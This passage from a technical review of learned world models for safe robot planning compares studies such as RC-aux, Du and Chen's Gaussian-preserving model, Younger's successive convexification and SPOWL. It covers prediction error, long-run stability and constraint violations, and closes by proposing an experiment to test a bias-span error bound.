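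The corrected checkpoint's error also depended on the actions. It was 0.068 with the action sequences from the log and 0.116 with actions held constant for five steps at a time, which are the only kind the planner can choose. The second figure is the relevant one for planning because it measures error on the kind of actions the planner would take. The bias-span bound uses the error on the planned policy's states and actions for the same reason.

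These results don't contradict the bias-span bound. The bound uses total variation error, while the error measured here is a squared distance between compressed states. Because TwoRoom is deterministic, a deterministic prediction has a total variation error of 1 unless it is exactly right, so the bound gives no information about any of the three checkpoints. The success rates also measure how often the agent reached a goal, not how often it violated a constraint.

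### Distances that ignore walls

A planner can fail even with perfect dynamics predictions if it measures progress badly. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together in the model's compressed space, so the planner sends the robot up to the wall instead of around it. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of models trained for short-term prediction.

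Their method, RC-aux, keeps LeWorldModel's design but changes its training. The model learns to predict many steps ahead from its own outputs, and a small added network learns to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. If a recorded run took 12 steps from A to B, the network learns that B is reachable within 12 steps but not within 11. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a shorter route that isn't in the log. The planner can then favour plans that pass through states from which the goal looks reachable in the remaining steps.

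One experiment compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel given extra training of the original kind, using 250 episodes per task. With RC-aux, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6% on Wall, a task with an obstacle, and from 88.8% to 98.0% on TwoRoom. It rose by 4.4 and 3.2 percentage points on two other tasks and fell by 0.4 points on the fifth.

Further tests separated the parts of the method. With the original planner, success on Wall was as follows:

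| Training | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| Original objective, extra training | 52.8% |
| Reachability added | 60.0% |
| Many-step prediction instead of one-step | 69.6% |
| Both changes | 74.8% |

Training on many-step predictions therefore accounts for more than half of the total gain on Wall. This suggests that prediction error did contribute to the problem there, but over the planner's horizon rather than over one step. On TwoRoom, reachability training contributed most. On Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, the retrained model did slightly worse than the comparison model unless the planner also used the reachability estimates, so the whole gain came from using those estimates in planning.

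The main comparisons use success rates, not measured prediction errors. They support the claim that the original model was hard to plan with, but only indirectly support the claim that it predicted well.

### Running a model for 100,000 steps

A long-run violation rate depends on the stationary distribution, which we learn little about from a ten-step test. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, design a model whose stationary distribution is known before anyone runs it.

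The model's state is a list of numbers, and its intended long-run distribution is a standard Gaussian in each of them. At every step, the model first rotates the state together with the action, which it expresses as Gaussian noise. A rotation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged. The model then replaces each resulting number h by

v = c·h + √(1 − c²)·ε,

where ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise. If h has variance 1, so does v, because c² + (1 − c²) = 1. A neural network chooses c at each step from the part of the rotated vector that doesn't contain h, so the distribution stays the same whatever the network has learned. A decoder turns states into images. To find out which images the model will produce in the long run, the designers can draw states from the Gaussian and decode them. Whether these images resemble the real ones still depends on training.

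Because c stays below a fixed limit less than 1, the effect of the starting state fades. The standard version also redraws the entire state from the Gaussian with probability 0.001 at each step. This satisfies minorization with α = 0.001, so the model's bias span is at most 1,000 for any cost between 0 and 1. But the real system doesn't make such jumps, so the redraws alone can add almost 0.001 to δ. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives almost 1, the full range of the cost, so this limit on the span can't produce a useful bound by itself.

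Du and Chen trained six types of model on images from twelve simulated control tasks, using three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 216 checkpoints. They ran the models for 100,000 steps and counted a run as surviving if its values stayed finite and within one million in absolute value.

| Type of model | Runs that survived | Squared error at ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the Gaussian | 100% | 0.127 |
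| Preserves it, without mixing state and action | 99.99% | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Gaussian transition | 51% | 0.071 |
| Penalty for a wrong long-run distribution | 44% | 0.112 |
| Extra training on multi-step predictions | 34% | 0.169 |
| Flexible transition (RealNVP) | 24% | 0.112 |

The ordinary Gaussian model had the lowest error at ten steps but lost almost half of its runs. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The true position follows x′ = 0.99x + standard normal noise, and the model has 1.001 in place of 0.99. Averaged over the true long-run positions, the excess log loss is only 0.003 nats per step, and the squared error of a ten-step prediction is 6% above the minimum. But the model pushes the position away from zero instead of pulling it back as the true system does, and after about 11,000 steps the model's position is typically more than one million from zero.

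Survival is a crude test because a run can stay within one million of zero and still produce images unlike the real data. Ten of the 36 checkpoints that preserved the Gaussian assigned low likelihood to real images, yet none of their runs went past that limit. Du and Chen therefore also compared the images after 100,000 steps with those decoded directly from the Gaussian. The two sets were almost equally far from the real data, so the forecast of the long-run distribution was accurate even when that distribution didn't match the real data.

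The experiment doesn't establish that a designer must give up short-term accuracy to get stability. The six types of model differed in how well they fitted the data, as well as in preservation. Exact preservation also wasn't necessary for survival, since no runs were lost when the model's outputs were multiplied by 1.001. On four of the tasks, Du and Chen also trained DreamerV3, an established world model with a larger network and longer training sequences. Its squared error at ten steps was 0.0024, compared with 0.121 for their model, and neither lost a run within 1,000 steps. They didn't measure DreamerV3's distribution at 100,000 steps.

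A correct long-run distribution under the data-collecting policy has limited use for planning, because a planner chooses other actions and reaches other states. Du and Chen bound the resulting drift away from the Gaussian by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' actions, but this divergence is infinite for a planner that picks one action with certainty.

In the planning tests, 172 of 348 evaluations failed because too few of the simulated plans had finite values. The model that preserves the Gaussian failed in 19 of its 36 evaluations, and no other type failed more times. In a separate test on a simulated oscillator with a planning horizon of 500 steps, this model's plans cost 0.242 more than an oracle's, while an ordinary Gaussian model's plans cost 0.001 more.

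### Violations that the model had flagged

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, counted violations directly. A simulated robot drove to goals among hazard zones in two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The easier task has eight zones, and the harder one has ten zones and ten vases. Touching a vase counts as a violation here. Younger trained the models on a fixed log and let the planner replan at every step.

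One network in the model estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. The planner subtracts a safety margin from this distance and requires that the remainder shrink by at most 5% per step. It finds a plan by successive convexification. It starts from the best of a set of sampled plans, replaces the problem near that plan with a simpler one that a solver can solve exactly, and repeats this up to 40 times.

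In the main comparison, 21% of 240 episodes ended in a violation. Two planners that used only sampling, with 128 times as many samples, had violations in 25% of episodes. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it disappears when the comparison includes all six models with a ten-step horizon. Each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped at the first violation, so these figures don't measure the long-run share of steps in violation.

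Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that broke the distance rule in the model. Each planner carried out these plans because it had no fallback. With successive convexification, a violation followed about one in 30 of the plans that broke the rule and about one in 2,000 of the others. As a prediction of a violation, a broken rule was therefore usually a false alarm, but the rule includes a margin and a limit on the speed of approach, so a plan can break it without entering a zone.

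These results help to separate three causes of violations. Unflagged violations are the clearest sign of model error, because the plan was safe under the model's predictions. With successive convexification, they occurred in 12 of 720 episodes. Model error may also have caused some of the flagged violations, since an earlier wrong prediction can bring the robot to a place from which every plan breaks the rule.

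The planner's search had a much larger effect. When Younger started successive convexification from the previous plan instead of a sampled one, the share of episodes that ended in a violation rose by 37 percentage points, to 58%. The models were the same, so their one-step errors on any given state and action were too, and the increase came from a worse search.

Violations can also occur because no permitted plan exists. On the harder task, increasing the margin from zero to 0.1 or 0.2 m reduced the violation rate from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 0.5 m raised it to 43%. At 0.5 m, the forbidden circles around the zones and vases have a total area of about 35 m² before subtracting overlaps, and the objects are spread over only 16 m². The search settled on a plan that broke the rule on 26% of steps at this margin, which suggests that no permitted plan was nearby. It almost never settled on such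 a plan without a margin. When the search finds no permitted plan, Younger's planner, like CAP's, carries out one of the less bad ones. On the easier task, which has more free space, the violation rate kept falling as the margin grew, from 57% to 7%.

Younger also checked whether the planners exploited the model's errors. Every planner's predicted return was too high by nearly the same amount, about 2, which is large given that the robot earned 1.3 per episode on the easier task. The error is in reward, not cost, and much of it comes by design from the value network, which estimates returns for better-than-average actions in the log. On the easier task, one sampling planner had violations in 18% of episodes with the smaller number of samples and 26% with the larger, which may be a sign of exploitation. The other sampling planner's rate rose only from 23% to 24%, so the first planner's increase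 may be chance.

### Fewer violations with the same kind of model

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, which combines a planner with a cautious trained policy. The planner looks three steps ahead and adds an estimate of what follows. SPOWL uses the planner's action only if, according to learned value functions, it is at least as rewarding as the policy's action and no more costly. Otherwise it uses the policy's action.

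They tested SPOWL on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 5 million training steps for each method. Its world model is based on TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores costs. SafeDreamer is an earlier world-model method that also aims for almost no violations. Four of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | SPOWL: return | SPOWL: cost per episode | TD-MPC2: return | TD-MPC2: cost per episode | SafeDreamer: return | SafeDreamer: cost per episode |
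|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

On all seven tasks, TD-MPC2's cost was at least 19 times SPOWL's. Their dynamics models are similar, so the gap is probably because only SPOWL takes cost into account, although each method trained on data it collected itself, which could also contribute. SafeDreamer often had the lowest cost, but it achieved almost nothing on several tasks, and a robot can keep its cost low by hardly moving, since it then enters few of the zones that incur cost.

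The study also reports a "cost rate" averaged over all of training, as in the original Safety Gym paper. SPOWL's cost rate on PointGoal1 is 1.33%. Its episode cost of 1.5 at the end of training corresponds to a rate of about 0.15% if episodes last 1,000 steps, so the training average is about nine times the final policy's rate.

Some violations in these experiments came from the form of the constraint rather than from prediction error. Latyshev and colleagues note that if each three-step plan may have a cost of up to 1, an episode of 200 steps can accumulate about 70 violations. The limit starts over each time the planner replans, as it did for the earlier robot that worked in a hazard zone at every step.

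Other violations came from underestimated costs. SPOWL trains several networks to estimate future cost and uses their average as a training target. Using the lowest estimate instead made the predictions too low, and dangerous violations followed. Using the highest made them too high and reduced performance. This is direct evidence that underestimating cost leads to violations, but the error was in the estimate of future cost, not in the one-step dynamics.

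### An experiment that would test the bound

None of the experiments described above measured all three of the one-step error, the bias span and the true violation rate for the same policy, so they can't show how close the bias-span bound comes to the real error when a planner has chosen the policy.

A suitable experiment could use a simulated floor with a few hundred cells, some of them hazardous, and known transition probabilities P. The researchers would generate logs of different lengths, fit a model P̂ to each one, and let a planner choose a policy within the limit d. For each policy they could calculate the predicted rate ĝ, the true rate g, the bias span in the model, and the mean δ both on the log and on the states and actions that the policy really visits. They would then compare three numbers:

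- the actual error, g − ĝ;
- the bound with the true mean δ, which is span(ĥ) × mean δ under the planned policy;
- the bound available to a designer, which uses the mean δ on the log and an assumed coverage ratio.

The gap between the first two numbers comes from errors that cancel or don't affect future costs. The gap between the last two comes from not knowing which states the policy will visit. Policies fixed in advance would serve as a control, since their errors shouldn't show the optimism that selection creates. The identity g − ĝ = μ(P − P̂)ĥ must hold exactly in every case, so checking it would also catch mistakes in the code.

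To test whether recovery time matters as the theory predicts, the researchers could vary the probability of leaving a hazard while keeping δ fixed. The bound will probably be looser than in the earlier example of failing steering, where the model made only one mistake, because fitted models make many, some of which cancel.

The same setup could separate the causes of violations. A linear program with the true P finds the lowest cost rate that any policy can achieve. If this exceeds d, the constraint is infeasible. Researchers would then run the same planner with P in place of P̂. If the constraint is feasible, any remaining excess over d comes from the planner. The change in g from switching back to P̂ is the effect of model error, which may be negative if the model overestimates the danger.

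For a larger simulator, the researchers would have to estimate these quantities. They could estimate the bias span by starting many runs of the model in different states and comparing the total costs, but the result would be too low if the sample missed the worst starting state. They would also need long runs to measure g. For the first robot, whose visits to a zone last about five steps, reaching a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 810,000 steps. If violations occurred independently at the same rate, 90,000 steps would be enough.
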